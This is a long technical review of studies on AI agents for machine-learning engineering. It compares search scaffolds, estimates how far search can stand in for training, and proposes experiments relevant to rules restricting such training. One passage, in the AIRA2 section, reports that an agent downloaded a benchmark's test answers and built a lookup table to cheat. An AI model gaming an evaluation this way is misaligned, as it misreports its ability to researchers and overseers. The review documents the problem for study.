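With GLM 5.2, Malena leads the next-best scaffold by 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, it ties with Arbor on medals and leads on percentile. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor leads, but the margin could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that a strong model does about as well without an elaborate scaffold, though Malena's large lead with GLM 5.2 may not carry over to other models.

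MLEvolve again loses partly because of how it selects submissions. With Kimi K3, it produced a medal-winning submission almost as often as Malena did, but selected it less often. A search scaffold with a better selection method might catch up.

For all the methods tested with GLM 5.2, the best submission so far improved quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after about five to ten, with later gains coming mostly in occasional jumps. In Malena, the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every turn, so GLM 5.2 cost about $12 per run, roughly six times as much as in AiScientist. The GPU costs more, at $24 to $85 for 24 hours. A user could therefore run the overnight experiment for less than $100 without writing a search program.

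Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have put more work into their own scaffold than into the others. They fixed bugs in MLEvolve and ScienceFlow that appeared only with GLM 5.2, and tried other settings for Arbor and ScienceFlow without clear gains. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals on ten tasks at maximum reasoning effort but won them in 25% of runs at medium effort, because shorter reasoning left time for 63 programs per run instead of 19. The team attributes the effect to that model's unusually long reasoning and adopted medium effort for it. Every other model ran at maximum effort, so MLEvolve might also have done better with GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 at a lower setting.

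The team could do only three or four 24-hour runs per task. It considers the evidence strong that Malena is no worse than the other scaffolds, but is less sure of the size of any lead. The intervals account for random variation between runs on the same 30 tasks, but not for the chance that a different set of competitions would favour another scaffold.

### Weaker models still gain from a scaffold

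Gemma 4 31B is the exception. The intervals for MLEvolve and Malena overlap on medals, but MLEvolve has a higher average percentile (42.9, compared with 32.4 for Malena), and the 10.5-point difference is statistically significant (6.4 to 14.7). MLEvolve's best submissions would have earned medals in 31.1% of runs, compared with 22.2% for Malena's.

One explanation is that a weaker model can't direct its own search for 24 hours, so it benefits from an outer program that does. Gemma also has a shorter context window, about 256,000 tokens, and may have lost important details when it summarised its history.

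If an exclusion rule did weaken a model, search might help that model in the same way, though probably only partly. In Malena, GLM 5.2 averages 69.7, so MLEvolve closes about 28% of the gap between Gemma and GLM 5.2. But the two models differ in size and in much else besides practice at machine learning, and Gemma is weaker at writing code generally. The study doesn't include a large model trained under the rule, which would still be a good programmer. Such a model might direct its own search nearly as well as GLM 5.2 does, or it might write sound software but choose experiments poorly.

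The four models also don't show a steady trend. Malena's percentile lead over MLEvolve is 16.0 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 15.4 with GLM 5.2 and 8.9 with Kimi K3. If stronger models needed an outer search less, Malena's lead should have been larger with Kimi K3 than with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### How the models search by themselves

The models in Malena search even though Malena has no search policy. Brilliantov and colleagues saved copies of the agents' code at intervals on ten tasks and had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each copy. In Malena, both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 usually built one complete program early and spent the rest of the run changing parts of it.

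In a competition on identifying individual whales from photographs of their tails, for example, GLM 5.2 settled on a two-part design within the first 17 of 80 saved copies. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and a second program finds the known whales with the most similar numbers. In the other 63 copies, GLM 5.2 kept this design but replaced the network with newer types, raised the image resolution, adjusted the threshold for declaring a whale new, and combined several models. At one point it estimated how much of the remaining error came from failing to recognise new whales and decided to improve the network first anyway, which is close to what an experienced engineer does between experiments.

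The mix of techniques also changed over a run. Malena's agents began with a balance of data preparation, features and network design, and later concentrated on combining models and other ways to gain the last fraction of a point. MLEvolve's mix settled after about a tenth of the run. In a separate experiment, agents with different time limits behaved differently from early on, which suggests they planned for the time they had.

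To see whether the agents only repeated standard recipes, the team gave each technique a rarity score,

1 − (runs on that task that used the technique) / (all runs on that task).

Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques. On a task about diagnosing eye disease, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 separately arrived at pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own predictions on unlabelled images become extra training data. Its rarity on that task was 0.9, and no run of MLEvolve or AiScientist used it there. But pseudo-labelling is well known among Kaggle competitors, so the models' training data may have described it many times, and its rarity among agents doesn't make it original.

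The models could also have memorised whole solutions. The team compared Malena's code with 1,350 real Kaggle solutions, measuring how much of the smaller file in each pair also appeared in the larger one. None of the 924,750 pairs exceeded the overlap threshold the team had set from pairs of independent human solutions. A second check, based on the meaning of the code, also found no unusual overlap. A model that remembered the answers should also have done nearly as well through the chat interface. These checks make copying unlikely, but they can't detect a general memory of what won each competition. Such a memory could make an exclusion rule look weaker on old competitions than it would be on new problems.

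Partly for this reason, the team also used 40 tasks from NatureBench, in which agents try to beat results published in recent *Nature*-family papers. With eight hours per run, GLM 5.2 succeeded in 21.7% of attempts in Malena, 17.5% in AiScientist and 10.8% in MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, the rates were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Here the agents could request their real test score any number of times, and only the best score counted. MLEvolve typically made half as many requests as Malena, which put it at some disadvantage.

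### What developers disclose about training

The study varies the scaffold and the model, but it doesn't control which tasks the models were trained on. If GLM 5.2 learned to run experiments by fixing ordinary software, an exclusion rule would have withheld little of that skill, and search would have little to restore. If it learned by being rewarded for training models, the same results would support the view that the skill has to be trained. The scaffolds would then add nothing because the model had already learned what they provide.

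The developers' technical reports don't settle which is true. *GLM-5* (2026), which Brilliantov and colleagues cite for GLM 5.2, describes more than 10,000 training environments made from real software problems in thousands of code repositories and nine programming languages. It also describes generated command-line tasks and an environment for making presentation slides. An earlier report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes reinforcement learning centred on web search and software engineering.

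None of these categories is called machine learning engineering, but they may include some of it. A repository of Python code can be a machine learning library, and a command-line task can require the agent to train a small classifier. Fixing a bug in a library until its tests pass gives no practice at improving a model's score, but training the classifier might. A developer who removed every environment with "machine learning" in its title could miss such tasks.

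*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is less specific. DeepSeek added examples of agents' work to a late stage of pretraining to improve the model's coding. It then trained specialist models separately, each by fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimization, and combined more than ten of them into one. For this last step, the final model writes its own attempts, and the training program reduces

Σ wᵢ · D(final model ‖ specialist i),

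where D measures how far the final model's word probabilities are from the specialist's, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. The report mentions specialists in mathematics and coding as examples, but its account of the method doesn't list the others. If one of them had practised machine learning engineering, the final model could have acquired the skill by imitation, without any reinforcement learning on such tasks of its own.

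The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general tasks, among other kinds. Kimi's launch announcement (2026) leaves the training details to the technical report.

The lack of disclosure matters most for the DeepSeek comparison, which is the study's only evidence about a change in training. *DeepSeek-V4* dates from June, but the final Pro model in the study is dated August. The report therefore can't show whether the extra practice that made the final version a better coding agent was all on ordinary software tasks or also included training other models.

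## Trained and untrained versions of one model, with and without search

Researchers who train a public model themselves know what practice they have added. By testing the model before and after training, both in a plain agent loop and in a search scaffold, they can compare the gain from search with the gain from practice. The fullest comparison of this kind is in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, an April 2026 paper from a team at Meta. The team trained three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with a method called SandMLE and tested two of them in several scaffolds.

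### Fast practice on small synthetic tasks

Reinforcement learning on real competitions is slow because every attempt trains a model on a large dataset. The Meta team started from 60 MLE-bench tasks, which averaged about 4 million data samples each. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for these tasks took an average of 196 seconds to run. The team therefore had language models invent similar competitions with only 50 to 200 samples, which cut the average run time to 14 seconds.

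The 60 seed tasks came from the harder grades of MLE-bench and its development set, which left the 22 Lite tasks for testing. The pipeline turns a seed into a new task in four steps:

1. A language model reduces the seed to its abstract structure, moves it to a new setting and adds a difficulty. In the paper's example, a task on sorting animal photographs into 23 categories becomes one on sorting photographs of road damage, with blur from the moving car that took them.
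2. A second prompt produces a program that generates the data and assigns the labels by a hidden rule. For the roads, the rule uses features such as contrast and the share of edge pixels. The program also runs simple baseline methods, and their scores help to set thresholds for the median and the three medals.
3. A third prompt produces the evaluator.
4. A fourth produces the task description.

An automatic check then discards any task whose thresholds are out of order or whose gold threshold is no better than a dummy submission's score. Of 1,200 drafts, 912 passed all the checks. The team used 848 for training and kept 64 for validation.

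The reward adds up milestones:

r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g.

Here f is the share of steps in the required format, and v is 1 if the agent produces a valid submission. The other four terms are 1 if the score passes the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds. A correctly formatted run earns 0.4 if its submission is valid but below the median, and 0.7 if it reaches bronze. When the team removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded only format and gold, the trained Qwen3-30B won no more medals than the untrained one, presumably because it reached gold too rarely to learn from it.

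Training consisted of 100 updates with group relative policy optimization. The model worked in a plain agent loop with at most 20 turns, and each program had to finish within 90 seconds. This teaches a model to run quick experiments on tiny datasets but gives it little experience planning a day of long training runs. A frontier developer's own environments might therefore add considerably more skill than SandMLE did.

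### Calculating the recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the gain that search gives an untrained model, divided by the gain that training gives the same model without search. If U is the untrained model's score and T the trained model's, then

R = (U with search − U without search) / (T without search − U without search).

A value of 1 means that search adds as much as training does. At 0 search adds nothing, and a negative value means that the untrained model did worse in the search scaffold. The paper's tables give these medal rates on Lite, with the number of medals in brackets:

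| Model | Scaffold | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Plain agent loop | 18.2% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 27.3% (6) | 31.8% (7) |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 9.1% (2) | 22.7% (5) |
| Qwen3-30B | Plain agent loop | 13.6% (3) | 27.3% (6) |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 13.6% (3) | 13.6% (3) |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 18.2% (4) | 27.3% (6) |

Counting medals avoids the rounding in the percentages:

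- Qwen3-14B in AIDE: (6 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 2
- Qwen3-14B in AIRA: (2 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −2
- Qwen3-30B in AIDE: (3 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0
- Qwen3-30B in AIRA: (4 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 0.33

The team also used 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, another collection of Kaggle tasks. An entry ranked p among N scores 100 × (1 − p/N), averaged over the competition's public and private leaderboards. The loop without search is MLE-Dojo's own agent.

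| Model | Untrained, plain loop | Trained, plain loop | Untrained, AIDE | Trained, AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.62 | 12.55 | 37.73 | 37.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.12 | 38.56 | 25.99 | 28.72 |

For the smaller model, the fraction is (37.73 − 9.62) / (12.55 − 9.62), or about 9.6. For the larger one, it is (25.99 − 29.12) / (38.56 − 29.12), or about −0.33. The six results range from −2 to 9.6. Taken literally, some rows support the view that search makes up for missing training, while others refute it.

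### Why the fractions swing so widely

With 22 tasks and one run, each medal is worth 4.5 percentage points, and Qwen3-14B gained only one medal from training. AIDE's fraction would have been 1 instead of 2 if the trained model had won one more medal, and undefined, with a denominator of zero, if the untrained model had won one more in the plain loop.

The Meta team reports no repeated runs or error bars, but other work suggests how large the noise is. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) cites a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for Lite results and treats differences below 5 points as noise. If each of the three scores in the recovery fraction has an independent error of σ, the standard error of R is roughly

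(σ / D) · √(1 + (1 − R)² + R²),

where D is the gain from training. With σ = 4.4, Qwen3-14B's fraction in AIDE is 2 with a standard error of about 2.4, and Qwen3-30B's in AIRA is 0.33 with a standard error of about 0.4. The formula is crude when D is as small as it is for the 14B model, but it shows that these results can't separate a full recovery from none.

A single unusual task can also change the result. Yang and colleagues note that AIDE produced no valid submission in three runs with any of three large models on an insult-detection competition, although other scaffolds did.

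The row for the untrained Qwen3-14B in the plain loop also contains an error. Its bronze, silver and gold rates add up to 27.2%, but its overall medal rate is 18.2%. The lower figure is probably right, because a submission must beat the median to win a medal, and only 18.2% did. If the true rate were 27.3%, AIDE would have added no medals and training would have lowered the model's medal count by one.

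MLE-Dojo has more tasks and a finer score, so chance explains less there. What inflates the 14B model's fraction is that it often failed to submit anything valid:

| | Plain loop, untrained | Plain loop, trained | AIDE, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, valid submissions | 27.4% | 40.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, average score of valid submissions | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| Qwen3-30B, valid submissions | 71.0% | 83.9% | 59.7% |
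| Qwen3-30B, average score of valid submissions | 41 | 46 | 44 |

Assuming the average scores count a failed submission as zero, training raised the 14B model's submission rate but not the quality of its submissions, while AIDE raised both. The 30B model already submitted fairly reliably, so it had less to gain from a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it to make repairs.

The baseline also differs between the two benchmarks. MLE-Dojo's agent was limited to 15 steps and 12 hours, whereas AIDE had up to 24 hours, so AIDE's gain partly reflects extra time. On Lite, the plain loop also allowed far fewer attempts than AIDE. But its prompt offers a tool that grades the submission, apparently in the tests as well as in training, while AIDE has to judge programs on validation data. For a version of Qwen3-30B that the team trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, the medal rate rose as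 the turn limit increased to 30, then fell as the history overflowed the context window. The paper doesn't report medal rates at different turn limits for the untrained model.

The gain from training also depends on the recipe. Qwen3-14B won six medals in the plain loop when the team first trained it to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's runs on the 60 seed tasks and then applied SandMLE. This doubles the gain from training, which is the denominator of AIDE's fraction, and so lowers the fraction to 1 even though the search is unchanged.

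### Trained models in the same search scaffold

A user can also put a trained model inside a search scaffold, where it may use the same search better and stay ahead.

On MLE-Dojo, AIDE narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained models. The trained model's lead shrank from 2.9 points in the plain loop to 0.1 in AIDE at 14B, and from 9.4 to 2.7 at 30B. At 30B, AIDE lowered both scores but lowered the trained model's more, so the smaller lead does not show that search helped.

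On Lite, adding the two models together reduces the noise a little. Out of 44 attempts in each scaffold, the medals were:

| | Plain agent loop | AIDE | AIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Trained | 11 | 10 | 11 |

Search almost closes the gap between the trained and untrained models in AIDE but widens it in AIRA. The trained models' totals also vary less, which fits the paper's conclusion that scaffolding alone doesn't produce robust skill. The untrained 14B model's results also support this, since it won three times as many medals in AIDE as in AIRA.

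Other results in the same tables count against it. The trained 30B model won six medals in the plain loop but only three in AIDE, so training didn't make its skill independent of the scaffold either. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports that trained models beat untrained ones in every combination of scaffold and benchmark, but in AIDE the two 30B versions tied on medals and the untrained one won more golds. On MLE-Dojo, moving the 14B model into AIDE added 28 points, compared with 3 from training.

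With the best of the three scaffolds for each model, the 14B model wins six medals untrained and seven trained, and the 30B model wins four untrained and six trained. Choosing scaffolds by their test results inflates all four counts, but on this evidence search makes up a good part of the difference between the untrained and trained models, though not all of it.

### Longer training and larger gains

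SandMLE's gains are so small that noise could hide almost any answer about whether search can replace training. Two later projects trained a stronger base model, Qwen3.6-35B, much more thoroughly. Together they cover most of the same comparison.

In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 5,758 tasks, mostly from Kaggle datasets and competitions, excluding competitions that overlap with MLE-bench. They used imitation and reinforcement learning to train the model in four operations: drafting, debugging, improving, and crossover, which combines two earlier programs into one. They then ran the trained and untrained versions in OpenMLE-Evo, an evolutionary search that uses the same operations. It selects parent programs by their score, recent improvement and how unusual their method is.

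The second project is *MLExpert*, which has no outer search. Its scaffold stores earlier programs and lets the model decide whether to continue, go back or change direction. The team also tested its models in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both projects allowed 12 hours per Lite task and three runs, so the medal rates of the 35B model can go side by side:

| Version of Qwen3.6-35B | MLExpert's scaffold | Claude Code | OpenMLE-Evo |
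|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.9% | 42.4% | 39.4% |
| After imitation of general coding and tool use | 47.0% | not reported | not reported |
| After further imitation of machine learning and scientific work | 62.1% | not reported | not reported |
| After reinforcement learning as well (MLExpert) | 72.7% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Trained on the four operators (Frontis-MA1) | not reported | not reported | 60.6% |

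Training adds 27 to 35 points here without search, which gives the recovery fraction a far better denominator than SandMLE's. Search adds almost nothing to the untrained model. The recovery fraction is (39.4 − 37.9) / (72.7 − 37.9), or about 0.04, with MLExpert's scaffold as the baseline, and (39.4 − 42.4) / (69.7 − 42.4), or about −0.11, with Claude Code as the baseline. This is the strongest evidence so far that the skill has to be trained.

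However, this comparison draws on two papers that used different hardware. MLExpert's experiments ran on an H200, a large data-centre GPU, while OpenMLE-Evo ran on a consumer RTX 4090 limited to 12 gigabytes of memory, which could have held the search back. But both papers report the same medal rates for two models run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: 68.2% for GPT-5.5 and 54.5% for MiniMax M3. This suggests that the hardware made little difference, at least for those models.

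Within OpenMLE-Evo, the trained 35B model scores 21 points higher than the untrained version on the same hardware. An older model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 34.9% to 53.0% after the same kind of training. Failed submissions explain only a small part of the 35B model's lead, since the untrained version made a valid submission on about 90% of tasks. But the training covered exactly the four operators that the search calls, so it may help more in that search than general practice in machine learning would.

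A better search might narrow the gap. An enhanced version of the search, OpenMLE-Evo-Max, adds advice distilled from other competitions and runs several experiments in parallel within the same total GPU time. With it, the trained 35B model reached 71.2%, 10.6 points higher than with the ordinary search. *Frontis-MA1* reports no run of the untrained model with OpenMLE-Evo-Max. If the untrained model gained the same 10.6 points, it would reach 50%, still about ten points below the trained model with the ordinary search.

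The same paper also compares OpenMLE-Evo with a coding agent on larger models, keeping the model fixed. The search raised the medal rates of GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 by 3 to 8 points. However, GLM-5.2 beat 71% of human entrants with the search, compared with 79% in Claude Code. Search therefore helped these models somewhat, but less than training helped Qwen3.6-35B.

Cai and colleagues' single-step training of Qwen3-30B gave a different result. If the first valid submission is taken as performance without search, search and training each added the same amount, so the recovery fraction is exactly 1. Yet the trained model was still far ahead after 12 hours of search. Cai and colleagues explain such a gap by saying that a model with fixed weights can't turn its failures into better decision rules, so it keeps returning to the same poor ideas. A first submission understates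 performance without search, because a model in a plain loop would normally go on to improve it.

On the ten tasks of NatureBench Lite, search did somewhat better. The untrained 35B model matched the published result on four tasks in Claude Code and on five in OpenMLE-Evo, while MLExpert matched it on seven in Claude Code, so the recovery fraction is one third. But in the original AIRA search, the untrained model matched only two. These counts come from a single run, and one fewer or one more success in OpenMLE-Evo would change the fraction to zero or two thirds.

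MLExpert's training stages also help test whether general coding training supplies the skill. In MLExpert's own scaffold, the full training added 23 medals over 66 attempts. Six came from imitating general coding and tool use, ten from imitating machine learning and scientific work, and seven from reinforcement learning. The estimate of six is uncertain because the untrained model's medal rate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. If it is accurate, imitating general coding and tool use supplied about a quarter of the gain.

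The same breakdown shows that the effect of an exclusion rule depends heavily on its wording. A rule that covers only reinforcement learning would withhold seven of the 23 medals, and a rule that also forbids imitating machine learning work would withhold up to 17. The model closest to one trained under the stricter rule had imitated only general coding work, and its medal rate was 47.0%. Neither paper reports testing that model in a search scaffold.

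### The experiment that is missing

All these studies add machine learning practice to a finished model rather than removing it from a developer's training. Qwen's developer may already have trained its models on machine learning tasks of its own, in which case the "untrained" models had some of the skill that a rule would withhold. These models are also small, and search may help a frontier model more because it proposes better experiments.

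A decisive test would start from one pretrained model and train two copies by reinforcement learning on the same coding, browsing and office tasks. One copy would also practise machine learning engineering. The other would train further on the permitted tasks, so that both copies receive the same amount of computation. A third copy could imitate recorded machine learning work without any reward, to measure how much of the skill a model could still gain under a rule that restricts only reinforcement learning. The developer would have to publish the task list so that others could check the permitted tasks for hidden machine learning work. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the result is likely to hold for frontier models.

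Each copy would then run in a plain agent loop, a long coding agent session, a greedy tree search such as AIDE and an evolutionary search. All four should get the same hours, GPU and limit on generated text, and none should see test scores. The researchers should adjust each scaffold separately for each copy, because a search designed around a trained model may suit that model best, as OpenMLE-Evo's operators probably suit Frontis-MA1.

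The tasks should come from competitions that ended after the model's training data cutoff, and there must be enough of them to estimate the recovery fraction precisely. If training adds 20 points and search recovers half of that, the formula above gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 around the recovery fraction for three runs on the 22 Lite tasks. With three runs on 75 tasks and the same noise per task, the interval would be about ±0.17. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about whether other competitions would give the same result.

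The researchers should publish the scores as well as the fraction. If general coding training supplies the skill, the two copies will score about the same without search, and dividing by that tiny difference will make the fraction meaningless. The other two views disagree about how close the restricted copy with search will come to the trained copy without it. How much each copy improves with search then shows whether the restricted copy can ever catch up with the trained copy when both use search.

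Testing two copies in four scaffolds on 75 tasks, with three runs per task, takes 1,800 runs of 24 hours each. At the GPU prices in Brilliantov and colleagues' study ($24 to $85 per run), this would cost $43,000 to $153,000, plus the cost of running the model. Training the copies would cost far more, and only a developer could do it at frontier scale.

A smaller experiment is possible now, because the Frontis-MA1 project is releasing its trained models and search code. Running Frontis-MA1-35B and its base model in a plain agent loop, on the same GPU as the search, would supply the two missing scores. With three runs per model on each Lite task, this would take 132 runs of 12 hours each, or about 1,600 GPU-hours.

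## What limits the search

In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model largely stopped improving within six hours. Whether more search would help such a model depends on why the search stalls. A user can rewrite a poor scaffold or pay for more experiments, but neither helps much once the model stops producing good ideas.

### The search policy and the operators

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They describe an agent as a search policy, a set of operators, a fitness function that estimates how good each program is, and rules for choosing an operator and for stopping. AIDE's search policy is greedy. Its fitness function in this study is five-fold cross-validation, in which each program trains a model five times, tests it each time on a different held-out fifth of the training data, and averages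 the scores.

With the parts separated, the team could change the policy and keep the operators, or the reverse. Besides greedy search, it tried an evolutionary policy, which picks parents in proportion to their scores and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search. Starting at the top of the tree, this policy moves from each program u to the child v with the highest value of

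Q(v) + c · √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

N(v) is the number of scored programs in the branch that starts at v, Q(v) is their average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets how strongly the policy favours branches with few scored programs, which get a large bonus from the square root. This is the upper-confidence-bound rule. UCB1 in Brilliantov and colleagues' study uses ranks instead of average scores. At the end of the branch, the model writes five revisions of the last program, and their scores update N and Q for every program above them.

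Suppose a program has 20 results in its branch. Its child A has 12 results that average 0.80, and its child B has 3 that average 0.74. With c = 0.25, the usual setting in the study, the values are

A: 0.80 + 0.25 · √(3.00 / 12) = 0.925

B: 0.74 + 0.25 · √(3.00 / 3) = 0.990

The policy therefore explores B, although A has the better average. If five new programs in B's branch also average 0.74, B's value falls to 0.90 while A's is 0.93, and the policy goes back to A.

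Toledo and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, with AIDE's operators on the 22 Lite tasks for 24 hours each. Raising c from 0 to 0.25 or 0.75 barely changed the medal rate, and evolutionary search did no better. Removing the summary of earlier attempts also had almost no effect. They conclude that AIDE's operators were the bottleneck.

They then rewrote the operators. The new prompts ask for simple ideas first and more complex ones once a program has several revisions. When the model improves a program, it sees only the earlier revisions of that program, which pushes it to try something different. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of failed repairs. The prompts also tell it to reason at length, and it wrote about twice as much text. Under the greedy policy, R1's medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Once the operators were better, Monte Carlo tree search helped a little,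 raising the rate to about 47%. The paper's headline result is a rise from 39.6% to 47.7%.

The team improved the operators by rewriting prompts, so the bottleneck doesn't show that the model lacked training. Running AIDE with o1-preview in the team's own software on an H200 GPU raised its result from 35.2% to 45.9%, a bigger gain than R1 got from the new operators and policies. OpenAI withdrew o1-preview before the team could try it with the new operators.

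*FML-bench* (2026) also found little benefit from elaborate policies. On 18 research tasks, a simple greedy search nearly matched a tree-search agent, the best of the six agents tested. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many changes would help, while broader searches tended to do better where few would. An earlier version with eight tasks, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that more varied solutions were associated with better results, but the 2026 version did not.

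With o3 as the underlying model, the greedy version of AIRA had a medal rate of 31.6% across all 75 competitions. But in 31 of them it won no medal in any of 20 runs, so repeating the same search would probably gain little on most of those 31.

### Choosing by a noisy score

A search can also find a good program and fail to choose it. Validation scores depend partly on which examples happened to land in the validation data. Suppose this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each program's measured accuracy. One program has a true accuracy of 0.81 and all the others have 0.80:

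| Programs compared | Chance that the better program gets the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 8% |

Among 99 programs with a true accuracy of 0.80, the luckiest will score about 0.825 on average, so the better program also needs luck to get the top score.

Ordinary noise like this wastes part of the search but doesn't make a longer search harmful. If the programs' true accuracies vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and comparing more programs still helps on average. Bugs in the scoring are more dangerous. Suppose one program in 200 contains a mistake that gives it a perfect validation score and a useless submission. The search has a 10% chance of finding such a program within 20 attempts, 63% within 200 and 92% within 500. Once a greedy search finds one, it will build on that program for the rest of the run.

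Toledo and colleagues measured the loss by giving the scaffold the test scores. When it used them only to choose the final submission, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When it used them throughout the search, the rate rose by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. Using the test scores only for the final choice recovered the whole loss for the tree and evolutionary searches, and more than 60% of it for AIDE and the other greedy search.

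Much of this loss is avoidable. When the team took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. A user with some fresh data could test the top few programs the same way.

Longer runs made the problem worse. AIDE's performance levelled off over 90 hours, while Brilliantov and colleagues' agents levelled off within ten hours. The medal rate of the greedy search with the new operators rose to about 53% and then fell, and the performance of Monte Carlo tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising throughout.

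### What AIRA2 changed

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, set out to remove three limits: too few experiments, unreliable scores, and operators that must produce a program in a single reply. Their scaffold runs an evolutionary search on eight H200 GPUs and starts a new experiment whenever one is free. If n programs have scores and a program ranks r-th among them, the chance of picking it as a parent is proportional to

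(n − r + 1)^(1/T).

At the study's setting of T = 0.2, with ten programs, the best program becomes the parent 45% of the time and the second best 27%.

The scaffold splits the labelled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of it. The scaffold uses 10% to score programs during the search and keeps the last 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the labels in either 10% and never calculate their own official scores. Each operator is now a short session in which the model can inspect data, run small tests and fix errors before it submits a program.

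The team tested the scaffold on 30 MLE-bench tasks, mostly of medium difficulty, and removed one component at a time. These are average percentiles on the human leaderboards:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents calculate their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
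| Operators limited to a single reply | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Eight GPUs, every attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Reliable scoring mattered most over long runs. When agents scored themselves, two extra days of search brought no improvement. According to the paper's table, hidden scores added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, though its text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Results were similar whether the scaffold chose the final program by its search scores or by scores on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier declines to inconsistent and faulty scoring, not to programs fitting the validation data too closely. Choosing the final program by test score would still have added about four points.

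Independent attempts made poor use of the extra GPUs. An eight-GPU search that started every attempt from scratch achieved results close to those of a one-GPU search that built on earlier programs.

A good deal of AIRA2's lead over other scaffolds comes from hardware. It used eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, while most rivals had 24. With 24 GPU-hours and Gemini 3.0 Pro, AIRA2 scored 56.8 on one GPU and 59.9 on eight, below MLEvolve's 64.1 with the same model. CobraAgent also had a higher medal rate than AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro after 24 hours (78.9% against 72.2%), despite a lower average percentile. However, AIRA2 is at a disadvantage because it holds back a fifth of the training data.

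Hiding scores from an agent can't stop it from finding the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but the team audited those results and found only six free of problems. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the test answers and built a table to look them up.

### The cost of each experiment

Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that a scaffold running one experiment at a time on a single GPU can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on tasks that need long training runs. Several teams have tried to get more from the same amount of computation.

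In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied how agents waste compute. They ran AIDE and a related scaffold, ML-Master, with GPT-5-mini on nine competitions with tabular data. Each scaffold had ten runs per competition, with two hours on 22 processor cores. In AIDE, 46% of the programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run, because the model gets an error message only when it is writing the program to repair that error. The team added a shared list of known errors and fixes to every prompt.

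The list cut repeated bugs to 7.8% and raised the share of programs that ran without error from 54.7% to 79.0%. AIDE's gold medals rose from 22 to 38 in 90 runs, and ML-Master's rose from 18 to 29. Practice in training might have taught the model some of these fixes, but the scaffold collected them within two hours.

Au and colleagues also told AIDE to spend more time tuning settings such as the learning rate, and report better scores on seven of the nine competitions. The two largest gains, 0.388 and 0.218, seem to come from fewer failed runs rather than better tuning. Without the instructions, four of ten runs failed on the competition with the larger gain, and three of ten failed on the other. Counting those failures as zero almost exactly reproduces both gains, without assuming any improvement in the successful runs.

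Their third change was Thompson sampling, another way to balance promising branches against neglected ones. The scaffold keeps a probability distribution for the quality of each branch, draws a random value from each and explores the branch with the highest draw. A branch that keeps failing gets low draws, so the scaffold soon moves to others. Thompson sampling cut the number of runs without any result from 33 to 15 out of 90 but did little to improve the best scores. Au and colleagues suggest the best scores changed little because models often write nearly the same program, which gives a better search policy few distinct programs to choose from.

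A shorter trial run can also stand in for full training. *ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold in which each new program first trains for one pass over a tenth of the data. If full training takes 20 passes over all the data, the trial needs about 1/200 of the training computation. The scaffold scores the result on ordinary validation data, on data with added noise and on data with some inputs hidden, then averages the three scores with adjustable weights. It also trains some of the programs fully. After five full runs, it refits the weights to match the full results, and it restarts the search if the weights have changed enough. The method could still reject a program that learns slowly but ends up better.

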